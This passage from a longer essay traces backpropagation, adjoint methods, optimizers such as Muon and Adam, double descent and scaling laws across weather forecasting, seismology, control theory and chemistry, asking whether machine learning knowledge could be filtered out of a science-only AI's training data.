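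The mathematician Andreas Griewank calls this the cheap gradient principle. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, explains that each elementary operation in the forward run has one matching operation in the backward run, which takes at most a fixed multiple of the forward operation's computation. To pass a rate of change backwards through the multiplication z = u·v, for example, the program multiplies the rate for z by v to get the contribution for u, and by u to get the contribution for v. Including the original multiplication, that makes three, and Griewank gives exactly 3 as the constant for calculations that use only polynomial operations, measured in multiplications.

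Other ways of counting give other constants, none of which depends on n. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) cites a 2008 textbook by Griewank and Andrea Walther for a constant that is always below 6 and typically between 2 and 3. Philip Wolfe, a specialist in optimization, wrote in 1982 that the ratio is usually 1.5, and that people commonly but wrongly believed it was n + 1.

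The principle holds for one output at a time. Computing the gradient of each of a model's m outputs can require an amount of computation that grows in proportion to m, and Griewank gives a simple function for which no method could avoid this. Training avoids this growth because the loss is a single number.

Reverse-mode automatic differentiation software can do all this without a person deriving anything. It records every elementary operation of a forward run, then goes through the record backwards, applying the chain rule to each one. It works on code with loops and branches as well as on layered networks, and Baydin and colleagues describe backpropagation as a special case of it.

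The backward run uses the forward values in reverse order, so the program must keep them in memory until then. The tank's gradient, for example, used x₁ and then x₀. In the simplest version, memory grows in proportion to the number of operations. Programmers reduce it by checkpointing, which means saving only some of the forward values and recomputing the rest. For a simulation of 1,000 steps, a program could save every 32nd state and rebuild the states in between as the backward run reaches them. It would hold just over 60 states at a time instead of 1,000, but would need roughly one extra forward run. Engineers who train large networks also use checkpointing, saving the values of some layers and recomputing the others. Griewank reports that more elaborate schemes can limit the growth of both memory and time to the logarithm of the number of operations.

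### Weather forecasts

A weather model calculates tomorrow's atmosphere from today's, but stations, balloons and satellites measure only parts of today's atmosphere, and with errors. Forecasters therefore combine these measurements with an earlier forecast, which is called data assimilation. In one method, 4D-Var (three dimensions of space plus time), they search for the starting state from which the model best reproduces the measurements made over a period of hours.

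Solvik, Penny and Hoyer (2024), in *4D-Var using Hessian approximation and backpropagation*, give the standard cost function, which is a loss under another name:

J(x₀) = ½(x₀ − x_b)ᵀB⁻¹(x₀ − x_b) + ½ Σ (yᵢ − H(xᵢ))ᵀRᵢ⁻¹(yᵢ − H(xᵢ))

Here x₀ is the unknown starting state and x_b is the earlier forecast of it, called the background. The model computes each later state xᵢ from x₀. The function H converts a state into predicted instrument readings, and yᵢ is the actual readings. The matrices B and Rᵢ hold the error covariances of the background and the measurements, so a reliable thermometer gets more weight than a poor one. This is penalized least squares, as in ridge regression, but with a simulation of the atmosphere in place of the linear model.

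To minimize J, forecasters need its gradient with respect to x₀. Let Mᵢ be the matrix of rates at which xᵢ₊₁ changes with xᵢ, and Hᵢ the matrix for the function H. The backward calculation starts from the last measurement, at time N:

λ_N = −H_Nᵀ R_N⁻¹(y_N − H(x_N))

λᵢ = Mᵢᵀ λᵢ₊₁ − Hᵢᵀ Rᵢ⁻¹(yᵢ − H(xᵢ))

and ends with

∇J(x₀) = B⁻¹(x₀ − x_b) + λ₀

At each time, the recursion carries the later errors back one step and adds the error at that time. For the tank, one more backward step gives λ₀ = a·λ₁ = −0.25. Because λ₀ is negative, raising the starting concentration slightly above 4 would also reduce the loss.

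In *Learning 4DVAR Inversion Directly from Observations*, Filoche, Brajard and colleagues (2022) derive the 4D-Var gradient by the adjoint method and state that this is equivalent to the backpropagation used to train neural networks. In both cases, one backward run computes the derivatives needed. Forecasters use them to adjust the starting state while keeping the equations fixed, whereas engineers training a network adjust the weights and keep the inputs fixed.

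The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has used a version of 4D-Var in its daily operations, and Griewank lists weather forecasting and oceanography among the first fields to use the backward method. For a long time scientists wrote the backward program by hand for each model, which took so much effort that programmers eventually built compilers to generate it.

Solvik and colleagues wrote their test models in JAX, a Python machine learning library that computes gradients by automatic differentiation, and minimized the 4D-Var cost function with optimizers from machine learning. In some of their tests, this was faster and more accurate than conventional 4D-Var. The test systems were small, from a ring of 6 variables to a simplified two-layer atmosphere with 8,192, whereas an operational forecast has many millions. Even so, a developer who wanted to keep the backward computation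 out of a science-only AI would have to leave out 4D-Var as well.

### Seismic surveys and optimal control

Geophysicists use the backward method to see underground. In full-waveform inversion they set off a source at the surface, record the waves that return, simulate the same experiment with guessed wave speeds, and adjust the speeds until the simulated recordings match the real ones. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A General Approach to Seismic Inversion with Automatic Differentiation*, write the simulation as

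Uₖ = A(θ)·Uₖ₋₁ + Fₖ₋₁

where Uₖ is the wavefield at time step k, F the source and θ the wave speeds. With dₖ for the recorded data, the adjoint method gives

λₙ = Uₙ − dₙ

λₖ₋₁ = A(θ)ᵀλₖ + (Uₖ₋₁ − dₖ₋₁)

gradient = Σ λₖᵀ (∂A/∂θ) Uₖ₋₁

The dye tank is a special case in which a single number replaces the wavefield, there is no source, and the only measurement comes at the end. Zhu and colleagues then derive the backward pass of automatic differentiation for the wave simulation and prove that it is mathematically equivalent to the adjoint method. The proof takes a few lines, because both methods compute sequences that start from the same value and follow the same recursion.

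The ADSeismic program runs on TensorFlow, a deep learning library. Geophysicists write only the forward simulation and no longer have to derive a new gradient for each kind of problem. Nearly the same code can therefore estimate wave speeds, locate an earthquake or reconstruct how a fault broke. Moving from ordinary processors to graphics processors made the program more than 20 times faster for sound waves and 60 times for elastic waves.

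In *Seismic Full-Waveform Inversion Using Deep Learning Tools and Techniques*, Richardson (2018) implemented full-waveform inversion as a recurrent neural network in which each time step is a layer and the wave speeds are the trainable weights. On a small one-dimensional example, Richardson computed the gradient by automatic differentiation, by the adjoint method and by changing the wave speed at each point in turn. The three gradients were similar, with small numerical differences, mostly at the edges.

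Richardson also found that the deep learning software, TensorFlow, managed memory less well than seismic programs did. It kept every wavefield in memory, and a seismic simulation can run for thousands of time steps, far more than the number of layers engineers usually trained through. Seismic programs had long dealt with this by compressing the wavefields, saving them to disk or recomputing them. Richardson concluded that geophysicists would probably still have to program the adjoint method themselves for surveys of realistic size. So an AI without deep learning libraries could still do seismic inversion, though much less conveniently.

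Telling the two subjects apart is harder here than it was for statistics, where the names of software libraries identified machine learning. A filter for "TensorFlow" would remove the papers by Zhu and colleagues and by Richardson, which are about imaging rock. A filter for "backpropagation" would remove papers by geophysicists who use the word for running recorded waves backwards through a model of the Earth. Some work belongs to both fields. In *Deep Neural Helmholtz Operators for 3D Elastic Wave Propagation and Inversion* (2023), seismologists replaced the wave simulator with a neural network, froze the network's weights and trained the wave speeds. One iteration for one earthquake took 0.4 seconds, compared with 140 seconds using a conventional simulator and the adjoint method. The speedup presumably comes mostly from the faster simulator, since the two ways of computing the gradient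 are equivalent.

Optimal control is where the backward equations first appeared. An engineer wants to choose a series of actions, such as the direction of a rocket's thrust at each moment of its climb, that minimizes a total cost such as fuel. Mizutani and Dreyfus, in *Stagewise Newton, differential dynamic programming, and neighboring optimum control for neural-network learning* (2005), write yₛ for the state at stage s, θₛ for the action and Lₛ for the cost at that stage. The backward equation is

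λₛ = ∂Lₛ/∂yₛ + (∂yₛ₊₁/∂yₛ)ᵀ λₛ₊₁

They describe this as a general form of backpropagation. In a neural network, the stages are the layers, the states are the neurons' outputs and the actions are the weights. An ordinary network has a cost only at its last layer, so the first term is zero at every other layer. The control version also allows costs at earlier stages, and Mizutani, Dreyfus and Nishio (2000) used this to train a network in which some neurons in the middle layers had their own target values.

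### Repeated invention

People in several fields found the method, often without knowing of each other. The main cases, as Griewank, Baydin and colleagues and others tell them, are these:

| Date | Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | Henry Kelley; Arthur Bryson | optimal control, such as the best flight path |
| 1962 | Stuart Dreyfus | the same, using only the chain rule |
| mid-1960s | Ostrowski | process models in chemical engineering |
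| 1960s | Hachtel and colleagues | better electronic circuits |
| 1970 | Seppo Linnainmaa | estimates of rounding errors |
| 1974–82 | Paul Werbos | derivatives of systems that change over time, then neural networks |
| 1980 | Bernt Speelpenning | a compiler that writes derivative code |
| 1986 | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams | training networks with hidden layers |
| 1987 | Andreas Griewank | an answer to a colleague's challenge |

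Linnainmaa told Griewank that the idea came one afternoon in a Copenhagen park. Computers round off every result, and Linnainmaa wanted to know how much each small error would change the final answer, which is what λ measures. Linnainmaa didn't present the method as an efficient way to compute gradients, and the work attracted little attention until Griewank telephoned in the late 1980s. Griewank's discovery began at Argonne National Laboratory, where Jorge Moré asked for an example of a function whose gradient could not be computed with about as much work as the function itself. The backward method explains why no such example turned up. By then Rumelhart and colleagues had already made backpropagation famous among neural network researchers.

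*Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure* (Dreyfus, 1990) showed that combining all the training examples into a single large network gives a standard optimal control problem. On this account, neural network researchers had rediscovered the Kelley-Bryson formulas, and their usual derivation by the chain rule was the one in Dreyfus's 1962 paper. Dreyfus had a personal interest in that history, but anyone can check the claim by comparing the equations.

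The table overstates the number of independent discoveries, since Kelley, Bryson and Dreyfus worked on the same problems in the same field. *Who invented backpropagation?* (Schmidhuber, 2014) traces their approach to the calculus of variations, which Euler used in the eighteenth century. Baydin and colleagues likewise see the essence of the method in the maximum principle of the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin, a rule from around 1960 for finding the best control of a system in continuous time. Even if the control theorists' work counts as one discovery, others reached the same recursion through work on rounding errors, compilers and neural networks.

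A developer would find it hard to withhold backpropagation from a science-only AI. Anyone who knows the chain rule and wants the gradient of a long calculation has a strong reason to apply the rule backwards, because this avoids repeating work. The AI wouldn't have to invent the method, because textbooks on control and data assimilation contain it. It would only have to apply the recursion to a model whose stages are layers and whose parameters are weights.

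### Why the control theorists did not build neural networks

That last step took a long time. Control theorists had the equations from the early 1960s, but networks trained with them became widely known only in 1986. Dreyfus came close in 1973, according to Schmidhuber's *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, by using the method to adjust the weights of controllers. But the usual parameters of a control problem were thrusts, valve settings and other physical quantities. The adjoint method gives no reason to think that fitting thousands of parameters with no physical meaning to a set of examples would be worthwhile.

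The neural network researchers of the 1960s had the opposite problem. They had layered networks, but most of their artificial neurons used a step function, which outputs 0 below a threshold and 1 above it. The slope of this function is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. The backward run multiplies by the slope at each layer, so every gradient before the step is zero. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff trained single neurons by gradient descent, then spent years looking for a way to train two layers at once. They needed to replace the step with a smooth function, such as the logistic curve that statisticians already used.

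Even people who had both halves doubted that the combination would work. When Rumelhart described the idea in 1982, Hinton objected that it could not break symmetry. If two neurons in the same layer start with identical weights, they receive identical gradients and remain copies of each other. Random starting weights solve this. Hinton also expected training to get stuck in local minima, where every small step makes the loss worse even though much better values exist elsewhere. No proof ruled this out, and Hinton went back to Boltzmann machines for a while before trying backpropagation again. Backpropagation was much faster than Boltzmann machines, and local minima did less harm in large networks than people had feared. Researchers learned this by training networks, so it is practical knowledge that someone with only the equations would lack.

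The delay is weak evidence about how long a science-only AI would take. Some of the delay occurred because computers in the 1960s were too slow to make large networks attractive. The rest occurred partly because researchers in each field read little of the others' work. Baydin and colleagues report that machine learning researchers were still laboriously deriving gradients by hand long after other fields had general software for it. An AI trained on all of science would have read the control theorists, numerical analysts and statisticians, and could try a small network on a fast computer in seconds, though it would still need a reason to try one.

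## Numerical optimization and linear algebra in training

A gradient gives the direction in which to change the parameters but leaves open how far to move and whether to take earlier steps into account. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the parameters, settles both. The simplest optimizer is gradient descent:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η∇f(xₖ)

Here x is the list of parameters, f the loss, ∇f its gradient and η the step size. Augustin-Louis Cauchy described the method in 1847 to calculate the orbits of heavenly bodies. Engineers who train neural networks combine it with two ideas from the 1950s and 1960s, one for handling noise and one for speeding up convergence.

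### Finding a dose from noisy trials

Suppose a pharmacologist wants to find the dose at which half of all animals respond to a drug. Each trial shows only whether one animal responded, so no single result says much about the right dose. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, gave a procedure for problems of this kind:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + aₙ(q − yₙ)

In trial n, xₙ is the dose, yₙ is the result (1 for a response and 0 for none), q is the target fraction and aₙ is the step size. With q = 0.5, aₙ = 1/n and a first dose of 2, a response from the first animal lowers the dose to 1.5. If the second animal doesn't respond, the dose rises to 1.75, and if the third does, it falls to about 1.58.

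The step sizes must meet two conditions:

Σ aₙ = ∞ and Σ aₙ² < ∞

If the steps added up to a finite distance, the procedure might never get from a bad first guess to the right dose. The condition on the squares makes the steps shrink fast enough for the random errors to average out. The choice aₙ = 1/n satisfies both conditions, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit while the squares add up to π²/6. Robbins and Monro wrote the first condition in a different but equivalent form, and proved that the dose then converges to the right one under fairly mild assumptions about the response curve.

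Stochastic gradient descent has the same form. The engineer wants the parameters at which the gradient is zero, and gets a noisy measurement of the gradient, gₙ, from a random batch of data. Replacing yₙ with gₙ and q with zero gives xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − aₙgₙ. Robbins and Monro also suggested testing a group of animals at each dose and using the average result, much as engineers average the gradient over a batch. *Stochastic approximation* (Lai, 2003) describes how the method grew into a subject of its own in optimization, control and signal processing.

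### Momentum and the condition number

Polyak (1964), in *Some methods of speeding up the convergence of iteration methods*, was concerned with solving equations of the form P(x) = 0, where P is usually linear, by successive approximation. Polyak's method adds part of the previous step to the new one:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η∇f(xₖ) + β(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)

Machine learning engineers call this formula momentum, but mathematicians call it the heavy ball method because it can be derived from the motion of an object with mass, as in lecture notes by Davenport and Romberg.

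Its advantage shows on a long, narrow valley such as

f(x, y) = ½(x² + 100y²)

The curvature is 1 along x and 100 along y. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is the condition number κ, here 100. A gradient descent step multiplies x by 1 − η and y by 1 − 100η. If η exceeds 0.02, y overshoots by more each time and the search diverges, but a step that small makes slow progress along x. The best compromise is η = 2/101, which shrinks both errors by the factor

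(κ − 1)/(κ + 1) = 99/101 ≈ 0.980

With the best choice of η and β, momentum shrinks the error in the long run by about

(√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) = 9/11 ≈ 0.818

per step. To reduce the error a millionfold, gradient descent needs 691 steps. At its long-run rate momentum would need 69, though a run that starts at rest from x = y = 1 takes 93 because it needs time to reach that rate.

Structural engineers use the same arithmetic to calculate how a building bends under load. The displacements u minimize the energy ½uᵀKu − fᵀu, where K is the stiffness matrix and f now stands for the loads. The gradient, Ku − f, is the unbalanced force. Joining stiff columns to flexible floors gives K a large condition number, as does dividing the structure into finer pieces. In dynamic relaxation, engineers give the structure a fictitious mass and damping and let it move until it settles, which is the same method as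 momentum.

Gradient descent converges slowly when the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. Fitting the Arrhenius equation is an extreme case, even though it has only two parameters. For measurements spread evenly between 300 and 400 kelvin, 1/T varies by less than 0.001, and the condition number is over ten million. Subtracting the mean of 1/T and dividing by its standard deviation brings the condition number down to 1, and gradient descent then finds the answer in one step. Numerical analysts call such a change of scale preconditioning.

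### Adam's rescaling

For a network with a billion parameters, the full table of curvatures would have a billion billion entries, so engineers need a cheaper preconditioner. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published the most popular one, Adam, in 2015. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, a report from the chip company NVIDIA, summarize it. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, the rule for each parameter x with gradient g is

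m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

x ← x − η·m/(√v + ε)

The running average m provides momentum, v tracks the typical size of the squared gradient, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. AdamW, the version most developers use for language models, adds weight decay.

In the valley above, the gradient at x = y = 1 is (1, 100), but Adam's first step is the same length in both directions. This works because the valley lies along the x axis. If it ran diagonally, x and y would have the same curvature, and rescaling them separately would not help. Adam also doesn't use the matrix structure of a layer's weights, whose rows and columns may be related.

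### Muon and the Newton–Schulz iteration

Muon, which Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, released as open code, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. Its name stands for "MomentUm Orthogonalized by Newton-Schulz". If G is the matrix of gradients for the weights W, then

M ← βM + (1 − β)G

W ← W − η·polar(M)

Any matrix can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain perpendicular directions and the diagonal matrix Σ contains the singular values, which measure how much M stretches each direction. The polar factor, polar(M) = UVᵀ, sets every nonzero singular value to 1. It is the orthogonal matrix nearest to M (for a rectangular M, the nearest matrix with perpendicular rows or columns of length 1). Replacing M with polar(M) prevents a few directions from dominating the update.

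Computing U and V exactly is slow on graphics processors, so Muon approximates the polar factor using only matrix multiplication. Amsel, Persson and colleagues (2025), in *The Polar Express*, give the classical Newton–Schulz iteration:

X₀ = M/‖M‖

Xₖ₊₁ = (3/2)Xₖ − (1/2)XₖXₖᵀXₖ

Dividing by ‖M‖, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, ensures no singular value exceeds 1. Each iteration then changes every singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³ and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. If the singular values of M are 4 and 3, those of X₀ are 0.8 and 0.6. One iteration gives 0.944 and 0.792, and three give about 1.000 and 0.995.

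Small singular values take longer because each iteration multiplies them by only about 1.5. Jordan therefore searched numerically for a polynomial that raises them faster and arrived at 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. Iterating this polynomial never converges, but the result is accurate enough for training. A singular value of 1 moves to 0.70, and Amsel and colleagues found that the error levels off at about 0.3.

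Günther Schulz published the underlying idea in 1933 as a way to invert matrices, and numerical analysts introduced the family of iterations for the polar factor around 1970. Amsel and colleagues list uses in electronic structure calculations and simulations of quarks. Their own method, Polar Express, uses a technique from approximation theory to choose the best polynomial for each iteration in turn. They trained a small language model with 124 million parameters on a billion tokens (words or word fragments). The final loss on new text was 4.197 with AdamW, 3.639 with Muon using Jordan's polynomial, and 3.588 with Muon using Polar Express. Exact computation of the polar factor doubled the time per training step and didn't lower the loss.

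Developers have since adopted Muon for much larger models. *Turbo-Muon* (2025) lists GLM-4.5 and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. Khona and colleagues compared Muon with AdamW by training a 72-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using batches twice as large for Muon. The model trained with Muon had a higher average score on coding tests (63.5 against 59.0) and a lower one on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0).

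Estimates of Muon's savings depend on whether they measure tokens, computation or training time. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needs 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same loss, while *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) cites a result that it doubles computational efficiency. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons on equal data. But AdamW did better on the language models for the same training time, because the standard Muon code spent more than half the time on the optimizer. *Gram Newton-Schulz* reorganizes Muon's iteration, which cuts the optimizer's time by up to half in trillion-parameter models.

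The theory of Muon is still incomplete. *A Quadratic Lens on Muon's Polar Update* (Shulgin, Laing et al., 2026) studies quadratic losses like the valley above, with a matrix of parameters in place of x and y. Gradient descent's guaranteed progress depends on the condition number of the curvature. With exact orthogonalization, Muon's guaranteed progress depends instead on the condition number of the matrix of remaining errors, so its basic step can be fast in a narrow valley but very slow when the error matrix has tiny singular values. A few Newton–Schulz iterations leave those tiny values small, as gradient descent would, and can therefore converge faster than the exact calculation, so a numerical analyst who made the iteration more accurate could make the optimizer worse.

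### Where training departs from numerical analysis

A numerical analyst fitting a model of moderate size would usually compute the gradient on all the data, work in double precision (about 16 significant digits), estimate the curvature, and stop when the gradient was close to zero, but engineers who train large language models do none of these things.

Engineers estimate the gradient from small batches of the training data. Khona and colleagues used 25 million tokens per batch in their AdamW baseline. At that size, training on a trillion tokens takes 40,000 steps, and computing the exact gradient once would take as much computation as the whole run. The random error in a batch's gradient falls with the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch only halves the error. Larger batches are still attractive because engineers can divide them among more processors. Khona and colleagues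 found that Muon trained stably with batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW deteriorated.

Muon's arithmetic is also coarse, since its matrix multiplications typically use bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose rounding errors can reach about 0.4% of a number. Adam's rescaling is crude in a different way, because it divides the gradient by its recent size, whereas a conventional diagonal preconditioner divides it by the curvature. Near a minimum, the gradient and its typical size shrink together, so Adam's steps don't automatically get shorter.

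Engineers also end training when the planned data run out, whether or not the parameters have converged to a minimum. Khona and colleagues held the step size constant for most of their run and then lowered it to 1% of its peak. Robbins and Monro's guarantee applies to a search that continues forever. Engineers don't aim for the lowest possible training loss in any case, because a model that reaches it may overfit.

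Scientists also use most of the rough numerical methods that engineers use for training. This makes it hard to use these departures as a boundary, with the science-only AI keeping the accurate methods and losing the rough ones. Such a boundary still seems more promising than a rule about formulas, since it concerns how people compute.

### The same methods in scientific computing

The clearest counterexample comes from quantum chemistry. CP2K, a program for simulating molecules and materials, has to determine which energy levels electrons occupy. Lass, Schade and colleagues (2020), in *A Submatrix-Based Method for Approximate Matrix Function Evaluation*, write the result, called the density matrix, as

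D = ½(I − sign(S⁻¹K − μI))S⁻¹

where K describes the electrons' energies, S the overlap between the functions that represent them, and μ the energy up to which electrons fill the levels. The sign function turns each eigenvalue (the matrix's stretch factor along one of its own directions) into −1 for a filled level or +1 for an empty one. For a symmetric matrix, this is the same as taking the polar factor. Lass and colleagues computed it with

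Xₖ₊₁ = (1/8)Xₖ(15I − 10Xₖ² + 3Xₖ⁴)

which is the fifth-degree version of Newton–Schulz. Polar Express arrives at the same coefficients if it runs for eight iterations.

They also used the same kind of hardware as Muon, four years earlier. On an NVIDIA graphics card's tensor cores, which are circuits for fast low-precision matrix multiplication, the iteration ran at 35 trillion operations per second in half precision, compared with 0.5 trillion in double precision. For a sample of liquid water, it settled after six to eight steps, with energies within 0.005 electronvolts per atom of the double-precision result. A filter that removed low-precision Newton–Schulz iterations would also remove this work.

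Scientists are usually more careful than machine learning engineers about recovering the accuracy lost to low precision. *Mixed Precision Fermi-Operator Expansion on Tensor Cores From a Machine Learning Perspective* (2021) describes half precision as generally too inaccurate for density matrices, and represents each single-precision matrix as a pair of half-precision ones. *Reducing Numerical Precision Requirements in Quantum Chemistry Calculations* (2024) describes a program that ran its early iterations in single precision and the last ones in double. In Lass and colleagues' half-precision runs, rounding noise hid when the calculation had converged. Habib, Finkelstein and Niklasson devised a stopping rule that handles this problem in *Efficient Mixed-Precision Matrix Factorization of the Inverse Overlap Matrix* (2024). A filter could perhaps keep papers that recover the lost accuracy and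 drop those that don't, but the papers it kept would explain the low-precision methods in more detail than the ones it dropped.

The other departures don't separate machine learning from other fields either. Pharmacologists worked with noisy measurements before anyone trained a large network. Geophysicists often stop an inversion before it reaches the minimum, because further steps would fit the noise in their recordings. Adam's rescaling is the most distinctive of the four, but scientists have adopted it and related methods along with machine learning software. For instance, Solvik and colleagues used machine learning optimizers to minimize their weather-forecasting objective function, and NequIP, a package for modelling the forces between atoms with neural networks, includes Muon's Newton–Schulz function copied unchanged from the original code.

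Filtering by name also works poorly. A filter for "Muon" would remove a large part of particle physics, where the muon is a heavier relative of the electron. A more careful filter could delete descriptions of the optimizer while removing almost no chemistry. The AI would still have learned the iteration from CP2K, how to run it on a graphics processor, and that low precision is sometimes enough. It would have to think of applying the iteration to a matrix of averaged gradients, and then find out by training a network that an error of 0.3 is tolerable.

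## What machine learning knows that the general tools do not supply

Machine learning researchers have learned many facts only by training networks, such as how much error Muon tolerates. If the other sciences don't contain these facts, a developer could perhaps withhold them from a science-only AI without removing its knowledge of statistics and calculus. The best-known candidate concerns model size, which seems to break a rule that every statistician learns.

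### Models with more parameters than data

Suppose a chemist has ten noisy measurements of a smooth curve. A straight line may be too stiff to follow the curve, and if so, it will be wrong in much the same way each time the chemist repeats the experiment. Statisticians call this error bias. A ninth-degree polynomial has ten coefficients, so it can pass exactly through all ten points, noise included, but a fresh set of measurements would give a very different polynomial. Statisticians call this instability variance. As a model grows, its bias falls and its variance rises, so its error on new data follows a U-shaped curve.

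The classical advice was to stop increasing a model's complexity near the bottom of the U-shaped test error curve. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a standard textbook's warning that a model with no training error "is overfit to the training data and will typically generalize poorly". Engineers instead trained networks with more parameters than examples until the networks fitted every example, and the networks still predicted well.

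One explanation was that the architecture or the regularization somehow kept these networks simple. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. They gave every training photograph a random label, so that there was nothing to learn, and trained the same networks with the same settings. One of them, a version of the Inception network with 1.65 million parameters, gave these results:

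| Labels | Random cropping and weight decay | Accuracy on training photographs | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | both | 100% | 89.05% |
| true | neither | 100% | 85.75% |
| random | neither | 100% | 9.78% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. The network memorized the random labels perfectly in only a small multiple of the usual training time. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network learned 95.2% of a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. So these networks can represent almost any labelling, and a limited range of functions can't explain why they predict well. Regularization doesn't explain it either, since removing both kinds lowered accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the puzzle as a learning algorithm that generalizes well without having a simple model class.

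Belkin and colleagues then varied the size of the model. In one experiment, they used a network whose first layer computed features with fixed random weights. They fitted only the output weights, by least squares, to 10,000 images of handwritten digits. When several sets of weights fitted perfectly, they took the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. The error on new digits followed the classical U and peaked at 10,000 features, where the model could first fit every training image but could not classify new digits. With more features, the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U. They named this pattern double descent.

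An ordinary network trained on 4,000 images of digits behaved similarly. With 784 input pixels, ten outputs and H hidden neurons, it has 795H + 10 parameters. A perfect fit needs about one parameter per image per class, or 40,000, which the network reaches at around 50 hidden neurons. The error rose near that size and fell beyond it.

Belkin and colleagues' explanation is that a model at the threshold has only one way to fit the data, and usually needs extreme coefficients to do it. A larger model can fit the data in many ways, so the fitting method can find a smoother one. In an example with ten data points, increasing the number of random features from 40 to 4,000 reduced the size of the coefficients from about 695 to 159.

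### Whether older theory already covered it

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that none of this is peculiar to neural networks, and that theory from before the deep learning boom describes it. Linear regression supports the argument, because there a statistician can calculate double descent directly. Take n = 100 measurements with noise of variance 1, inputs that are independent standard Gaussian variables, and d parameters. Choosing the smallest perfect fit where there are several, the average squared error that the noise adds to a new prediction is

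d/(n − d − 1) for d < n − 1

n/(d − n − 1) for d > n + 1

This is 1.0 with 50 parameters, 10 with 90 parameters, and 98 with 98 parameters. It is back down to 11 with 110 parameters, 1.0 with 200, and 0.11 with 1,000. The larger models also miss part of the signal, so the total error may not keep falling. These formulas come from random matrix theory, which physicists and statisticians both use.

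Wilson's example is a polynomial of very high degree, with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of x. If the data lie on a line, the fit is nearly a line, and if the data are noise, the polynomial bends to pass through every point. A Gaussian process, the model behind kriging, also fits CIFAR-10 with partly random labels and still predicts reasonably well. Wilson calls the common principle a soft inductive bias, which means allowing every function but preferring the simple ones.

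The formal version is a limit on the error rate R for new data, given the error rate R̂ on n training examples:

R ≤ R̂ + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

This limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ. P is the weight that the modeler gave the fitted function before seeing the data, which can be set from the length of the compressed file that stores the model. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs. The Inception network, stored at the usual 32 bits per parameter, takes up 53 million bits, so the formula gives a limit of about 19, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. If the network could be compressed to 8,000 bits, the limit would be 24 percentage points above the training error, with 95% confidence. Researchers have compressed networks with millions of parameters far enough to guarantee an error below 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

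The record is mixed on whether the theory predicted the behaviour of large networks or explained it afterwards. Some people did anticipate it. David MacKay wrote in 1995 that Bayesians commonly fitted models with more parameters than data points, and Neal's work on infinitely wide networks dates from the same period. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites work from 1989 onwards, including a 1998 paper titled *Regularization by adding redundant features*. Much of the cited work was by physicists who treated learning as a problem in statistical mechanics.

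Yet a well-known 2006 textbook used Bayesian reasoning to recommend a polynomial of intermediate degree. Wilson attributes that result to a badly chosen prior. The formula above also requires a trained network, because the modeler has to measure the training error and the size of the compressed file. An engineer in 2010 could not have used it to predict that a large image network would be compressible, and Wilson considers it an open question why larger networks compress better. Informative limits for large networks became widely known only around 2022, ten years after such networks came to dominate image recognition.

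So a science-only AI with good statistics could probably work out that a huge model need not overfit. It would have less reason to expect neural networks in particular to do so well. Wilson says they are distinctive mainly for representation learning, the ability to learn which inputs count as similar. Two photographs of different faces turned to the same angle have little in common pixel by pixel, but a network trained to predict the angle learns to treat them as alike. Kernel methods can learn similarity too, but neural networks do it unusually efficiently with images, sound and text. Wilson says it isn't entirely clear why.

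### Scaling laws

Most language models are not in the regime where parameters outnumber data. Their developers have a fixed amount of computation and must decide how much of it to spend on a bigger model and how much on more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted their losses with the formula

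L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinite model and infinite data, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The other terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data.

Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations: a multiplication and an addition for each parameter and token in the forward run, and twice as many in the backward run. Replacing D with C/(6N) and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the condition for the best split:

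αA/Nᵅ = βB/Dᵝ

If α and β are equal, N and D should both grow with the square root of C. All of this is ordinary calculus, but calculus does not determine the values of A, B, α and β.

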